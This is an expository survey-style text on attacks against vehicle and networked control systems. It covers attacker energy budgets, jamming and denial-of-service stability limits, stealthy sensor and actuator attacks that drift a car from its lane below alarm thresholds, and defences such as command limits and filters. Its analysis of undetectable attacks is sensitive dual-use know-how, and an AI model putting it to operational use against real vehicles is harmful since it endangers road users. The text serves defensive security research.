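With $h = 0.4$ metres and $r = 0.5$, the offset at the end of a period stays below 0.8 metres, inside the margin of 0.85. With $r = 0.6$, the limit is 1.0 metre, and an attacker who always pushes the same way could bring the offset to 0.40, 0.64 and 0.78 metres at the ends of the first three periods, and past the margin at the end of the fourth. The limit equals the margin at $r \approx 0.53$, so a slightly weaker controller can allow the attacker to push the car out of its lane.

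The fraction depends on both the controller and the length of the period. If the hatchback starts off-centre but parallel to the lane, its controller leaves 41 per cent of the offset after one second and 9 per cent after two. A single fraction is a simplification, because the car's error includes its heading as well as its offset. A careful calculation has to show that a combined measure of the two shrinks.

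The bound also applies only at the end of each period. The offset can be larger during a period, because the attacker may use the new budget before the controller has removed the old offset. If the controller never increases the offset, and the budget can add at most $h$ at any point in the period, the offset during a period is at most $h/(1-r) + h$. For $r = 0.5$ that is 1.2 metres, so the 0.8-metre bound doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

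### Errors that grow by themselves

The sum $1 + r + r^2 + \dots$ has a finite limit only if $r$ is below one. Otherwise, the largest error an attacker can cause grows without limit as the attack gets longer. At $r = 1$, the controller removes none of the existing error, and ten periods at 0.4 metres each can add up to 4 metres. When $r$ is above one, the error grows even without further attack. With $r = 1.2$, ten periods can produce an error of 10.4 metres, and an attacker who spends only the first period's budget still causes an error of 2.1 metres by the end of the tenth.

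One example is reversing with a trailer, where a small angle between car and trailer grows unless the driver corrects it. A driving policy whose mistakes compound outside its training data may behave similarly.

For systems like this, the harm an attacker can do depends heavily on how the budget limits saving energy for later. *Joint Effects of Jamming Interference and Disturbance in Wireless Networked Control Systems* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2018) studies an unstable system that receives its commands by radio. The attacker chooses the jamming power at each step, and more power makes a command more likely to be lost. If nothing else disturbs the system, a low enough cap on the long-run average jamming power guarantees that the error dies out on average.

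A small constant disturbance is enough to break this guarantee, because some error then always remains. The attacker can wait, save up power, and then jam many commands in a row so that this error grows. Without the disturbance, the controller would reduce the error to almost nothing during the wait, leaving the attack little to amplify. Cetinkaya and colleagues prove for a one-dimensional system that such an attacker can push the error past any chosen size, with a probability as close to one as desired, however low the cap on its average power.

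Suppose the error grows by 20 per cent a step without control, and the disturbance adds one centimetre a step. By their formula, 26 lost commands in a row take the error past a metre. If jamming reliably enough to do this takes ten times the permitted average power, the attacker must first wait 235 steps, or about 12 seconds at 20 steps a second. They restore a bound on the average size of the error, when the permitted power is low enough, by limiting the power in every time window, with a small allowance for bursts.

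### One budget for two channels

Suppose an attacker can reach both a sensor and the steering, and that the budget already puts both signals on a common scale. Falsifying the sensor moves the car 0.3 metres for each unit of root energy, meaning the square root of the energy spent on that channel, and biasing the steering moves it 0.4 metres. In a linear model the two effects add. If $p$ and $q$ are the root energies spent on the two channels, the attacker wants to make $0.3p + 0.4q$ as large as possible while keeping $p^2 + q^2 \le 1$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

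$$0.3p + 0.4q \;\le\; \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}\,\sqrt{p^2+q^2} \;\le\; 0.5 .$$

The attacker achieves 0.5 metres by using 36 per cent of the energy on the sensor and 64 per cent on the steering. An equal split gives 0.495 metres, so the attacker doesn't need to know the gains precisely. With separate budgets of one unit each for the sensor and the steering, the attacker could achieve 0.7 metres.

A defender who tests each channel alone would measure at most 0.4 metres and might use that as $h$. With $r = 0.5$, the defender would then calculate a limit of 0.8 metres at the end of each period. The correct value of $h$ is 0.5, which gives a limit of 1.0 metre, at which the car would be outside its lane.

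This assumes that the attacker can make both effects peak at the same moment and in the same direction. If the timing doesn't match, the combined effect is smaller. The Gramian already accounts for this, because the matrix for two channels is the sum of the matrices for each.

### Jammers that have to rest

A jammer with limited energy may have to switch off for part of each period. Shisheh Foroush and Martínez (2012), in *On Single-Input Controllable Linear Systems Under Periodic DoS Jamming Attacks*, ask whether an operator can always exploit these pauses. In their setup, the operator sends commands by radio to an unstable single-input system, which holds the last command it received while the jammer is active. The operator has an exact model of the system, can measure its state, and knows the jammer's period and the shortest time it is off in each period. No other disturbance acts on the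 system.

The operator chooses a number $\lambda$ that sets how fast the error would shrink if commands always got through. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger commands and more frequent updates, all made while the jammer is off. Over a full period, the error is multiplied by at most $C(\lambda)$, which plays the same role as $r$ in the renewal calculation. Shisheh Foroush and Martínez prove that $C(\lambda)$ falls to zero as $\lambda$ increases, so for any jammer of this kind, however short its pauses, some choice of $\lambda$ makes the error shrink from one period to the next.

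The proof covers only systems of order four or less, where the order is the number of quantities that make up the state, because it relies on general formulas for the roots of a polynomial, which exist only up to degree four. The method also worked in a simulation of one system of order five. A linear car model with offset, heading, sideways velocity and turning rate has order four, and adding steering lag makes it five.

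The control effort needed may be a bigger obstacle in practice. In a third-order example with a period of one second, the bound guarantees stability once $\lambda$ reaches 210 for a jammer that is active half the time, and 1360 for one active 90 per cent of the time. The hatchback's lane-keeping controller has a $\lambda$ of about 2. The largest feedback gain in the example grows with the cube of $\lambda$, so countering the more active jammer takes a gain about 270 times as large. The bound is cautious, so smaller values may be enough, but the theorem allows commands of any size, which real steering cannot carry out.

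### How long and how often an attacker may block

An attacker who knows that the controller relies on regular pauses can stop pausing regularly. De Persis and Tesi, in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013), therefore assume no pattern at all and limit only the share of time for which the attacker can block communication. Their argument compares two rates. While messages get through, a measure of the error shrinks at a rate of at least $\omega_1$, and during a blockage it grows at a rate of at most $\omega_2$. The error dies out in the long run if the shrinking outweighs the growth, which it does when the blocked share of time is below

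$$\frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}.$$

With rates of 1 and 3 per second, the attacker may block up to a quarter of the time.

Many short interruptions can do more harm than a single long one of the same total length. After each interruption ends, the controller still has to wait for its next scheduled attempt, which adds a little to the time lost. De Persis and Tesi account for this by dividing the permitted share by $1 + \Delta_*/\tau_*$, where $\Delta_*$ is the longest wait between attempts and $\tau_*$ is the shortest interruption. If the controller tries every 0.05 seconds, interruptions of one second reduce the permitted share by about 5 per cent, while interruptions of 0.05 seconds halve it.

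Later work adds the limit on how often blocking may start, which allows a fixed number $\eta$ of new blockages in any interval plus the interval's length divided by $\tau_D$. If $1/\tau$ is the permitted share of blocked time and $\Delta$ the time between transmissions, the condition for stability becomes

$$\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{\Delta}{\tau_D} < \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}.$$

The second term charges each blockage one transmission period.

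This condition applies to a controller that only reacts to new measurements. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016), Feng and Tesi give the controller a model of the system. The controller uses the model to predict missing measurements and resets it each time a real one arrives. The limit on the right then rises to 1. No controller can achieve a higher limit against every attack that meets the two conditions, because at 1 the budget allows an attacker to block all the time, or to block only for an instant at each scheduled transmission, which destroys every message with almost no total blocked time.

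Feng and Tesi simulated an unstable system for 50 seconds, with transmissions every 0.1 seconds. The attacker blocked communication 52 times, for a total of 38.8 seconds, and about 80 per cent of the transmissions failed. The left side of the condition was 0.88, and the system with the predictor stayed stable. For the simpler controller, the older theorem guarantees stability only up to a value of 0.032. That guarantee is very conservative, since in simulation the simpler controller stayed stable with up to about 40 per cent of transmissions failing.

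The predictor must be next to the actuators so that it can keep sending commands during a blockage. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2017) treats the case where the attacker can block commands as well as measurements. The controller sends a sequence of future commands each time, and the actuator stores them and applies them in order when nothing new arrives. The limit is then below 1, but it rises as the stored sequence gets longer. With rates of 1 and 3 per second, transmissions every 0.05 seconds, a burst allowance of one second and $\eta = 1$, the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.60 for two seconds of stored commands and 0.92 for ten seconds.

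All these theorems concern stability, which means that the error stays bounded and, without disturbances, eventually goes to zero. A car can meet this condition and still leave its lane. The burst allowance $\kappa$ appears in the stability limits only in the formula for stored commands, but it has a large effect on how big the error gets early on. An attacker limited to 10 per cent of the time plus a one-second burst can block continuously for the first 1.1 seconds. If the error itself grows exponentially at a rate of 3 per second during a blockage, it increases 28-fold in that time, and an offset of 3 centimetres becomes 84 centimetres.

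One step in the 2016 proof is more useful for a car. It shows that the time between successful transmissions never exceeds

$$\frac{\kappa + \eta\Delta}{1 - 1/\tau - \Delta/\tau_D} + \Delta .$$

The maximum gap can serve as the time without correction in the first calculation. With $\kappa = 1$ second, $\eta = 1$, $\Delta = 0.05$ seconds and $\tau_D = 1$ second, the gap is at most 1.3 seconds for a permitted share of 10 per cent and 2.4 seconds for 50 per cent. If the attacker also pushes the car sideways during the gap, the energy needed to move it 0.85 metres is about 1.0 m²/s³ for the 1.3-second gap and 0.16 m²/s³ for the 2.4-second gap.

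### How much of the actuator's range an attacker needs

*Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2019) studies when every possible controller must fail, whereas the theorems about blocking show when a particular controller succeeds. The defender wants to keep the state inside a fixed safe set forever. The attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the actuator's range, and the defender controls the rest. The defender sees the exact state but has to choose a command before knowing what the attacker will add.

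A system with a single state shows where their threshold comes from. Let $u$ be the largest total command and $\rho$ the factor by which an uncorrected error grows in one step. Even a perfect defender cannot prevent an error of size $\alpha u$, because the attacker acts last. By the next step that error has grown to $\rho\alpha u$, and the attacker can add another $\alpha u$. The defender has to cancel the old error completely or errors will accumulate, and has only $(1-\alpha)u$ to do it with. This works only if $\rho\alpha \le 1-\alpha$. When $\rho$ is at least one, the defence therefore fails for

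$$\alpha > \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

Trodden and colleagues prove that this share is also enough for the attacker in systems with many states, if the fastest-growing error has a real, positive growth factor. At $\rho = 1$, the attacker needs more than half of the range. In one of their examples, $\rho$ is about 2.5 and 29 per cent of the range is enough.

For a car the threshold would probably stay close to one half, because the steps are short. At 20 steps a second, even an error that doubles every second grows by only 3.5 per cent per step, which gives a threshold of 49 per cent.

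When errors do not shrink by themselves, the size of the safe set does not affect this threshold. A wider set only makes the attack take longer. For example, if $\rho = 1$ and the distance to the edge of the safe set is ten times what a full command achieves in one step, the formula shows that an attacker who has 20 steps needs 74 per cent of the range, and one who has 100 steps needs 55 per cent. When errors shrink by themselves, the width does affect the threshold. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a safe set five times as wide as the effect of a full command, the threshold is 75 per cent. If the set is ten times as wide or more, the theorem gives no share that guarantees success.

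An attacker whose share is below the threshold may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient for success but not necessary. In the numerical examples, smaller shares than the formula predicts were enough. The theorem also assumes the best possible defender, and ordinary controllers are much weaker. Against the hatchback's controller, a constant bias of just over 2 degrees can hold the car 0.85 metres off centre. That is 7 per cent of the maximum steering angle if the steering can turn 30 degrees either way.

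*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) extends the result to errors that oscillate or alternate in sign, and to attackers whose disturbance does not use up part of the defender's range. When errors grow by themselves, such an attacker needs more than $1/\rho$ times the defender's strength. This agrees with the earlier result, since a share of $1/(1+\rho)$ gives the attacker exactly that ratio. In one example, a double integrator, which is the same kind of system as a car drifting sideways without correction, the exact threshold was slightly below the one the paper calculated.

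Blocking a command completely amounts to adding its exact opposite, so the attacker needs as much strength as the defender. If errors grow on their own, an attacker can succeed with less strength.

The defender in these theorems already knows that an attack is possible and sees the true state at every step. Above the threshold, detecting the attack therefore doesn't help unless the defender can also take control away from the attacker. This is a reason to limit what a corrupted command can make the actuator do.

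### What linear models leave out

For a car, the most important omission is the tyres' limited grip, which restricts the attacker as well as the defender. On ice, a car may manage only about 1 metre per second squared of sideways acceleration, which moves it at most half a metre in one second. No amount of attack energy can push it 0.85 metres in that time, although the formula gives a finite energy for this.

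The defender's correction has the same ceiling. A car drifting sideways at 0.64 metres per second moves another 20 centimetres sideways before an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared stops it, but only 4 centimetres at 5 metres per second squared. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to follow the road, which leaves less for corrections. A value of $r$ measured on a dry, straight road may therefore be far too low for a wet bend, which would make the limit $h/(1-r)$ too low as well.

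A linear model is also valid only near one speed. In the bicycle model, the sideways acceleration from a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed. Moving the car a given distance sideways with a steering bias therefore takes a sixteenth as much energy at 120 kilometres per hour as at 60.

Perception and planning don't fit the linear pattern either, because they ignore small errors and react to large ones, so their response has no fixed gain per unit of attack energy.

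Nonlinear systems also have reachable sets, but Nguyen and colleagues note that they are rarely convex and that a formal analysis usually means solving a partial differential equation. Researchers often approximate these sets instead, by sampling or with learned models. A sampled set can miss the most harmful attack, so it doesn't give the guarantee that the ellipsoid gives for a linear model.

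## What alarms can and cannot guarantee

The calculations so far took the attack budget as given. The alarm threshold may be the only limit on that budget for an attacker who fully controls a sensor and wants to stay unnoticed.

### From residual to alarm

*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a common alarm design. At each step, software uses a model of the vehicle to predict its current state from the last state estimate and the last command. The difference between this prediction and the estimate from the new sensor readings is called the residual. It is rarely zero even without an attack, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The software averages the size of the residual over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

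Suppose the hatchback measures its lane position 20 times a second, and the residual normally follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The simplest alarm goes off when any single residual exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the prediction and can replace the reading can keep the residual just below that threshold at every step. If the software corrects its position estimate by a tenth of each residual, a threshold of 15 centimetres lets the attacker move the estimate 1.5 centimetres per step away from the true position. The controller keeps the estimate in the centre of the lane, so the real car drifts away from the centre at about the same rate.

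| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Undetected drift | Time to drift 0.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.1 seconds | 20 cm/s | 4.3 seconds |
| 15 cm | 19 seconds | 30 cm/s | 2.8 seconds |
| 20 cm | 13 minutes | 40 cm/s | 2.1 seconds |
| 25 cm | 24 hours | 50 cm/s | 1.7 seconds |

Tightening the threshold from 25 to 15 centimetres slows the attacker by 40 per cent but increases false alarms from one a day to one every 19 seconds.

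Averaging gives a better trade. Over 20 steps the random errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is only 1.1 centimetres. Noise then pushes the average past 4.5 centimetres as rarely as it pushes a single residual past 20, and the attacker can cause a drift of only 9 centimetres a second instead of 40. The price is a slower response to sudden attacks. A jump of 25 centimetres, which the single-reading alarm would catch at once, has to last four steps before the average crosses its threshold. (Zhang and colleagues average the size of the residual without its sign, so less of the noise cancels, but an attacker can't hide by alternating between left and right.)

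### Detection deadlines

The window's maximum length depends on how soon the car could reach an unsafe state. Zhang and colleagues calculate that time while the system is running. They start from the most recent state estimate that has left the window without an alarm, and compute the set of states the car could reach from there under any command the actuators can carry out and any disturbance within a fixed bound. The detection deadline is the last step before this set touches the unsafe region. They use a slightly oversized set that is quick to compute, so any error makes the deadline too early.

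For example, take a car that is travelling parallel to its lane and can accelerate sideways at up to 5 metres per second squared. With 0.85 metres to spare on each side, the deadline is 11 steps, or just over half a second. The deadline is 6 steps with 0.3 metres to spare and 21 steps with 3 metres.

The method sets the window equal to the deadline, up to a fixed maximum. The alarm therefore reacts quickly but gives more false alarms when the vehicle is close to danger, and reacts more slowly with fewer false alarms when there is plenty of room. Shrinking the window would skip some readings, so the software goes back and checks them. Zhang and colleagues tested the system in several simulators and on a small-scale autonomous vehicle.

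As with the single uncorrected push, a correction that starts only at the deadline may come too late. In the 11-step example, the car could by then be moving sideways at 2.75 metres per second. A designer would have to subtract the time a correction takes from the deadline, which in this example may leave no time.

A more basic problem is that the window length limits the delay only for attacks that push the average over the threshold. The slow drift in the example never does, so its false readings leave the window without raising an alarm. The software then treats them as trustworthy and calculates the next deadline from them.

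### When no detector is good enough

A better detector might catch the slow drift, so Khazraei and colleagues ask what any detector could achieve. A detector is useful only if it raises an alarm more often during an attack than without one. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do this, and $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector's alarm probability under attack exceeds its false-alarm probability by more than $\epsilon$. Against an attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$, a detector with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm has at most a 10 per cent chance of catching the attack.

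The test uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the readings with and without the attack. An attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the divergence is zero, and $\epsilon$-stealthy if the divergence never exceeds $\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$, which is close to $\epsilon^2$ when $\epsilon$ is small.

The readings can stay this close to normal because the attacker changes the shift between the real car and the "fake state" according to the car's own laws of motion. The imaginary car described by the readings therefore responds to steering as a real one would, and the controller keeps it in its lane. The only evidence is a tiny jump when the attack begins, which the controller removes like any other small error. A controller that corrects errors faster removes this evidence sooner, making the attack harder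 to detect. Nothing corrects the shift itself, because it never appears in the data. If the car's errors would grow without a controller, the shift grows too.

The attacker needs a full model of how the vehicle moves, but not of its noise. In a nonlinear system, the right shift also depends on the vehicle's true state. Khazraei and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, an attacker with an exact estimate of that state can make $\epsilon$ as small as desired. Without an estimate, the attacker has to trade stealth against impact, and the attack's success depends on how tightly the controller normally holds the vehicle. In their simulation of an inverted pendulum, the residual grew as the attacker's estimate got worse, but the pendulum still reached an unsafe angle.

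The attacker's need to know the vehicle's state gives a car little protection, because a car keeping its lane at constant speed is close to linear. In a linear system, the shift caused by the attack evolves in the same way wherever the vehicle is, so the attacker doesn't need to know the state. The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second and was steered by a policy trained with reinforcement learning on camera images and heading readings. The attacker falsified both the images and the readings. One alarm used a chi-square test, which scored each squared residual against its usual variance. Another used CUSUM (cumulative sum), which added up evidence over time.

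Both alarms had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step. At 100 steps a second, that is about five false alarms a second, far too many for a real car. Even so, over 1,000 runs the alarms went off no more often during the attack than before it, while the car moved away from the centre of its lane. But the attack was slow. In the linear model behind it, the car's shift grows by about 2.5 centimetres a second, so it would take 34 seconds to reach 0.85 metres.

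The theorems give conditions under which such attacks exist, but a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect that a vehicle whose errors die out without control would be protected, but they leave the proof to later work.

### Attacks disguised as natural disturbances

For an attacker who interferes with the vehicle's inputs and tries to make it look like wind or other natural disturbance, detectability turns out to be attack energy under another name. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, show that if $\theta_t$ is the bias the attacker adds, measured relative to the strength of the natural disturbance, the divergence is

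$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \lVert\theta_t\rVert^2\,dt ,$$

or half the expected attack energy. Two standard inequalities then limit every detector:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) + P(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{D/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{false alarm}) + P(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-D}.$$

At an attack energy of 1, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed attack add up to at least 0.5, so a detector with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm misses at least 45 per cent of such attacks. At an energy of 4, the sum could be as low as 0.07, and the same detector might miss only 2 per cent. An attacker who wants to avoid detection must therefore limit the attack's energy, even if the equipment imposes no limit.

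In a linear model, it is easy to calculate how far an attacker with that energy limit can push the car. The Gramian that describes which states the attacker can reach is also the covariance of the random motion that the natural disturbance causes. If gusts normally move the car about 5 centimetres either way, an attacker with an energy of 1 can add at most 5 centimetres, and one with an energy of 4 can add 10. These deviations are far smaller than those a sensor attack can cause, but Patil and colleagues favour the defender by assuming that the detector observes the disturbance directly. A real car has to infer it from sensors that may themselves be under attack.

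They also prepare the controller for such an attacker by treating the problem as a game in which the controller chooses commands that perform well under the worst disguised disturbance. They find those commands by simulating many random trajectories, and test the method on a simple wheeled robot and a cruise control.

### The largest error behind a silent alarm

A designer may need to know how wrong the state estimate could be in the worst case, which probabilities do little to show. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this error for linear systems. The attacker in this analysis replaces every sensor reading and keeps the residual at or below the alarm threshold $\nu$ at all times. This attacker must know the software's current estimate, which earlier work showed an attacker can calculate from a model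 and the true readings.

If disturbances never exceed $d$, the largest errors are at most

$$e_{\text{normal}} = g_1 d, \qquad e_{\text{attack}} = g_2 d + g_3 \nu ,$$

where each $g$ is the greatest factor by which the system can amplify that input. In their example, an abstract system with two states, $d$ is 0.5 and a threshold of 1.72 is just high enough to rule out false alarms. The normal error is then at most 1.22, and the error under an undetected attack at most 19.37.

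About 5 of the 19.37 comes from the first term, $g_2 d$, which does not depend on the threshold. This term accounts for ordinary disturbances, whose effect on the estimate is no longer corrected once the attacker has replaced the readings. Halving the threshold would lower the bound to about 12, and even a threshold of zero would leave it at four times the normal error. Other defences can fail if they ignore this larger error. In a simulation, a safety filter that allowed only for the normal error let the attacked system become unsafe, while one that allowed for the larger error kept it safe.

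Stafström and colleagues prove that with a threshold high enough to rule out false alarms, the error bound under attack is never below the normal one and equals it only in rare cases. Guaranteeing that an attack cannot raise the bound above normal therefore usually means accepting some false alarms. Lowering the threshold may add few at first, since in many of 1,000 randomly generated systems they could lower it by a quarter without many more false alarms. They also redesigned the estimator to limit the attacker's influence on it, which reduced the error bound under attack but usually raised the normal one.

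These bounds are finite only if the system settles down without measurements. A car's lane position does not, because a car that points slightly to one side keeps moving that way. If an attacker replaces all the readings, the error can grow without limit, like the drift in the first table, which continues for as long as the attack does. Stafström and colleagues suggest using a local controller to stabilise the system, but this would help only if the controller had measurements the attacker can't reach.

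### Sideways motion that the sensors miss

What a car measures can matter as much as the alarm threshold. Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles*, study zero-dynamics attacks, in which an attacker disturbs an actuator without affecting the measured outputs. In their model, the attacker adds a turning moment, which separate motors in the wheels could produce, and leaves the steering alone.

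A car that measures only its turning rate cannot detect a sideways slide that involves no rotation. Such a slide decays on its own. Shaaban and colleagues simulated a sports utility vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second that was already sliding sideways at 5 metres per second when the attack began. The sideways speed was close to zero a second later, but by their model the vehicle would have moved about a metre sideways in that time.

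If the car measures only sideways acceleration, its weight distribution and tyres determine whether the hidden motion fades or grows. Eslami and colleagues found that it faded in the original vehicle but grew without limit in the model when they moved the front axle 10 centimetres further from the centre of gravity. They point out that worn rear tyres or poor rear grip could have a similar effect. Measuring both turning rate and sideways acceleration eliminates the hidden motion, and the inertial unit in an ordinary car can supply both measurements.

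The extra measurement doesn't stop attackers who can also falsify readings. Eslami and colleagues compare three kinds of attack on a car's sideways motion:

| Attack | Access needed | Model of the car needed | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | sensor readings, plus commands if the attacker wants to disturb the car directly | no | can push it off course, but not along a chosen path |
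| Zero-dynamics | commands | yes | limited if the hidden motion fades |
| Covert | commands and sensor readings | yes, at least approximately | close to full control of sideways motion |

In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands, calculates the effect on the readings, and subtracts that effect from them. In a detailed simulation of the hatchback, the corrected readings still differed slightly from normal because the attacker's linear model didn't match the car exactly. Whether an alarm would detect the attack depends on how large this difference is compared with the noise.

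Physical limits affect the three attacks differently. When an actuator reaches its limit, it clips the precisely shaped signal of a zero-dynamics attack, which exposes the attack. A replay attack stays hidden because the recorded readings don't depend on what the actuator does. A covert attacker who knows the limits can stay within them and still cause a large deviation by applying small inputs over a long time.

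*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, a study from October 2026, suggests that attackers can use recordings of normal driving instead of a model. An attack learned from such recordings moved a simulated electric car 2.51 metres out of its lane without triggering any of five detection systems. In a real-time test that connected truck hardware to a simulation, the attack changed the speed by about 8 kilometres per hour and stayed below the alarm threshold. The attacker still needs long recordings and access to the vehicle's internal network, and conditions during the attack must resemble the recorded ones.

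### Protected sensors and active exposure

All the sensor attacks above become harder if the attacker can't reach every relevant sensor. On Khazraei and colleagues' simulated car, the attacker had to falsify the heading as well as the camera image, so a protected heading sensor would have provided independent evidence of the attack. That evidence would have been weak, because the hidden change in heading was only a tenth of the sensor's normal noise. Detecting it clearly would have required averaging about 1,600 readings, or 16 seconds of driving, and by then the shift in position would have reached 40 centimetres.

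A defender can create evidence of an attack by adding small, deliberate disturbances to the vehicle's own commands, as Tian, Li and Zhong proposed in September 2026 in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*. The software uses the protected sensors to work out every state the vehicle could be in, and therefore every reading an uncompromised sensor could give. The vehicle responds to the disturbances, but an attacker who is simulating normal behaviour doesn't know about them, so the false readings move away from the possible ones. A reading outside the possible range proves that the sensor is compromised, provided the noise stays within its assumed limits.

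In a test on a simulated drone with a trusted inertial unit and barometer, an attacker falsified the satellite positioning and lidar data. A chi-square alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate did not go off. With active exposure, the software identified the false satellite data after 1.7 seconds and the false lidar data after 4.6 seconds. Under a stronger attack, these times fell to 0.7 and 1.4 seconds, so an attacker who wants more time before discovery has to do less damage.

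These times are somewhat optimistic because exposure began at the same moment as the attack. In practice, the sensors must look suspicious before exposure begins, and a stealthy attack is designed to avoid that.

The size of the added commands is a bigger difficulty for cars. Tian and colleagues calculated that the drone needed added accelerations of at least 1.47 metres per second squared before they could predict the method would work, and that 2.94 would be enough. They used a limit of 2. A drone in open air has room for this, but a car that accelerates sideways at that rate for one second moves a metre, more than the 0.85 metres it has to spare. A car might use gentler inputs for longer, or brake and accelerate instead of steering, but the simulation didn't test either.

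The method also depends on keeping the added commands secret. Some covert attackers can read the command channel, so they could include the added commands in the simulation that produces the false readings.

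## Defences that come with a mathematical guarantee

An alarm helps only if it goes off in time, and a careful attacker can avoid triggering it. Other defences work without detection. They limit what a corrupted command can do, or they choose commands that are safe for every position the car might actually be in. A proof then covers every attack within a stated budget, as long as its assumptions hold. These defences usually reduce performance somewhat in ordinary driving.

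### Command limits tighter than the hardware's

Software next to the actuators can block commands above a limit, even when the engine, brakes or steering could deliver more. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) calculate how tight such limits must be. They assume the attacker can replace every limited command at every step, indefinitely. This covers attackers who change the commands directly and those who feed the controller false readings, because both affect the vehicle through the same commands.

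The calculation resembles the earlier one for renewable budgets, in which the controller left a fraction $r$ of the old error and each period added at most $h$. Kafash and colleagues look for a matrix $P$ and a number $a$ between 0 and 1 such that the quantity $V(x) = x^{\top}Px$ satisfies

$$V(x_{k+1}) \;\le\; a\,V(x_k) + (1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{u_i^2}{c_i^2},$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th command and $c_i$ its limit. With $m$ commands the sum is at most $m$, so if $V$ starts at zero it never exceeds $m$. The states with $V \le m$ form an ellipsoid that contains the whole reachable set. An optimiser then makes the limits as large as it can without letting the ellipsoid cross into the dangerous states.

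The method was tested on a simulated platoon of three vehicles travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, one metre apart. Each vehicle keeps its distance using its own radar or lidar, and adds a further acceleration command based on radio messages from the others. The attacker controls this added command. With the command limited to about 1 metre per second squared, an attack that began after 25 seconds made two vehicles collide. The optimiser cut the limits to about 0.2, and the same attack no longer caused a collision. In the model, a constant attack can shorten a gap by up to 3.5 metres at the old limits and 0.6 metres at the new ones. The remaining 40 centimetres of the one-metre gap allow for attacks that vary over time and for the ellipsoid being larger than the true reachable set.

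The new limits make vehicles take longer to reach the desired speed. At the tightest one, the radio-based command alone takes 16 seconds to change a vehicle's speed by 10 kilometres per hour, compared with 2.5 seconds at a limit of 1.1 metres per second squared.

The guarantee also relies on the part of the controller that the attacker can't reach. The proof applies only if the radar-based distance control works correctly, so it doesn't cover attacks on the radar. For lane keeping, limits would be useless without a trusted controller underneath, because any constant nonzero steering angle eventually takes a car off a straight road.

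Suppose the hatchback's lane-keeping controller is trusted and a remote computer can add to its steering command. The controller returns the car to the centre without overshooting, so the most harmful attack of a given size is a constant bias. Limiting the addition to 2 degrees keeps the car within 0.83 metres of the centre, inside the 0.85-metre margin. But the remote computer could then no longer command a 3.5-metre lane change, which would need 8.4 degrees. Such a limit makes the dangerous states unreachable for everyone, including the legitimate driver software, so it suits states that are always dangerous, such as a collision, better than states that are dangerous only at certain times.

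### Filtering commands instead of capping them

*Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2021) proposes placing a filter between the controller and the actuators. The filter can weaken slow and fast commands by different amounts, whereas a fixed cap limits a brief correction as much as a sustained push. If the system is stable on its own, the optimiser finds a suitable filter, and the size of the attacker's commands stays within a known limit, the attacker cannot drive the system out of its safe set.

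The designer also limits how much the filter may distort commands. Distortion is measured as the difference between the original and filtered commands, relative to the original, at the frequency where it is greatest. A tighter limit preserves more of the normal control performance but makes a safe filter harder to find.

The example is a small abstract system with two actuators, and the permitted distortion is 61 per cent. With the published coefficients, the filter reduces very slow commands to about 45 per cent of their original size and very fast ones to about 46 per cent, so its main effect is to roughly halve every command.

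The example may not have needed a filter. The ellipsoid that Escudero and colleagues computed for the unprotected system extended beyond the safe set, and they concluded that attacks could damage the actuators. But each actuator settles at two thirds of its command, and no command can exceed 2, so the actuator's state cannot exceed 1.33, well below the safe limit of 8. The ellipsoid was far larger than the true reachable set. An approximation like this never misses a real danger, but it can lead a designer to weaken the controls for no benefit.

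### Choosing a safe set that the attacker can see

Both of these methods assume a fixed limit on the attacker's commands. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) instead models an attacker who divides a budget between channels. The defender first chooses the shape of a safe set, within which the controller must keep the system, and the attacker divides the budget after seeing this choice. The score is the worst-case margin by which the controller can keep the next state inside the set. If the margin is zero or more, the system never leaves the set.

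The attacker can split the budget in infinitely many ways, but the software needs to check only a few. For a given safe set, the margin is a concave function of the split within each of a finite number of regions. A concave function takes its lowest value at a corner of its region, so checking the corners gives the exact minimum. The game reduces to a small number of linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

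The example is frequency control in a power grid. The attacker has a budget of 0.6, and disturbing the grid's mechanical power uses twice as much of it per unit as disturbing the frequency. With the best safe set, the margin is 0.64 if the attacker puts the whole budget into either channel, and 0.76 if they split it equally. Splitting made an attacker stronger under the energy budgets discussed earlier, but it doesn't here because this budget adds up sizes without squaring them.

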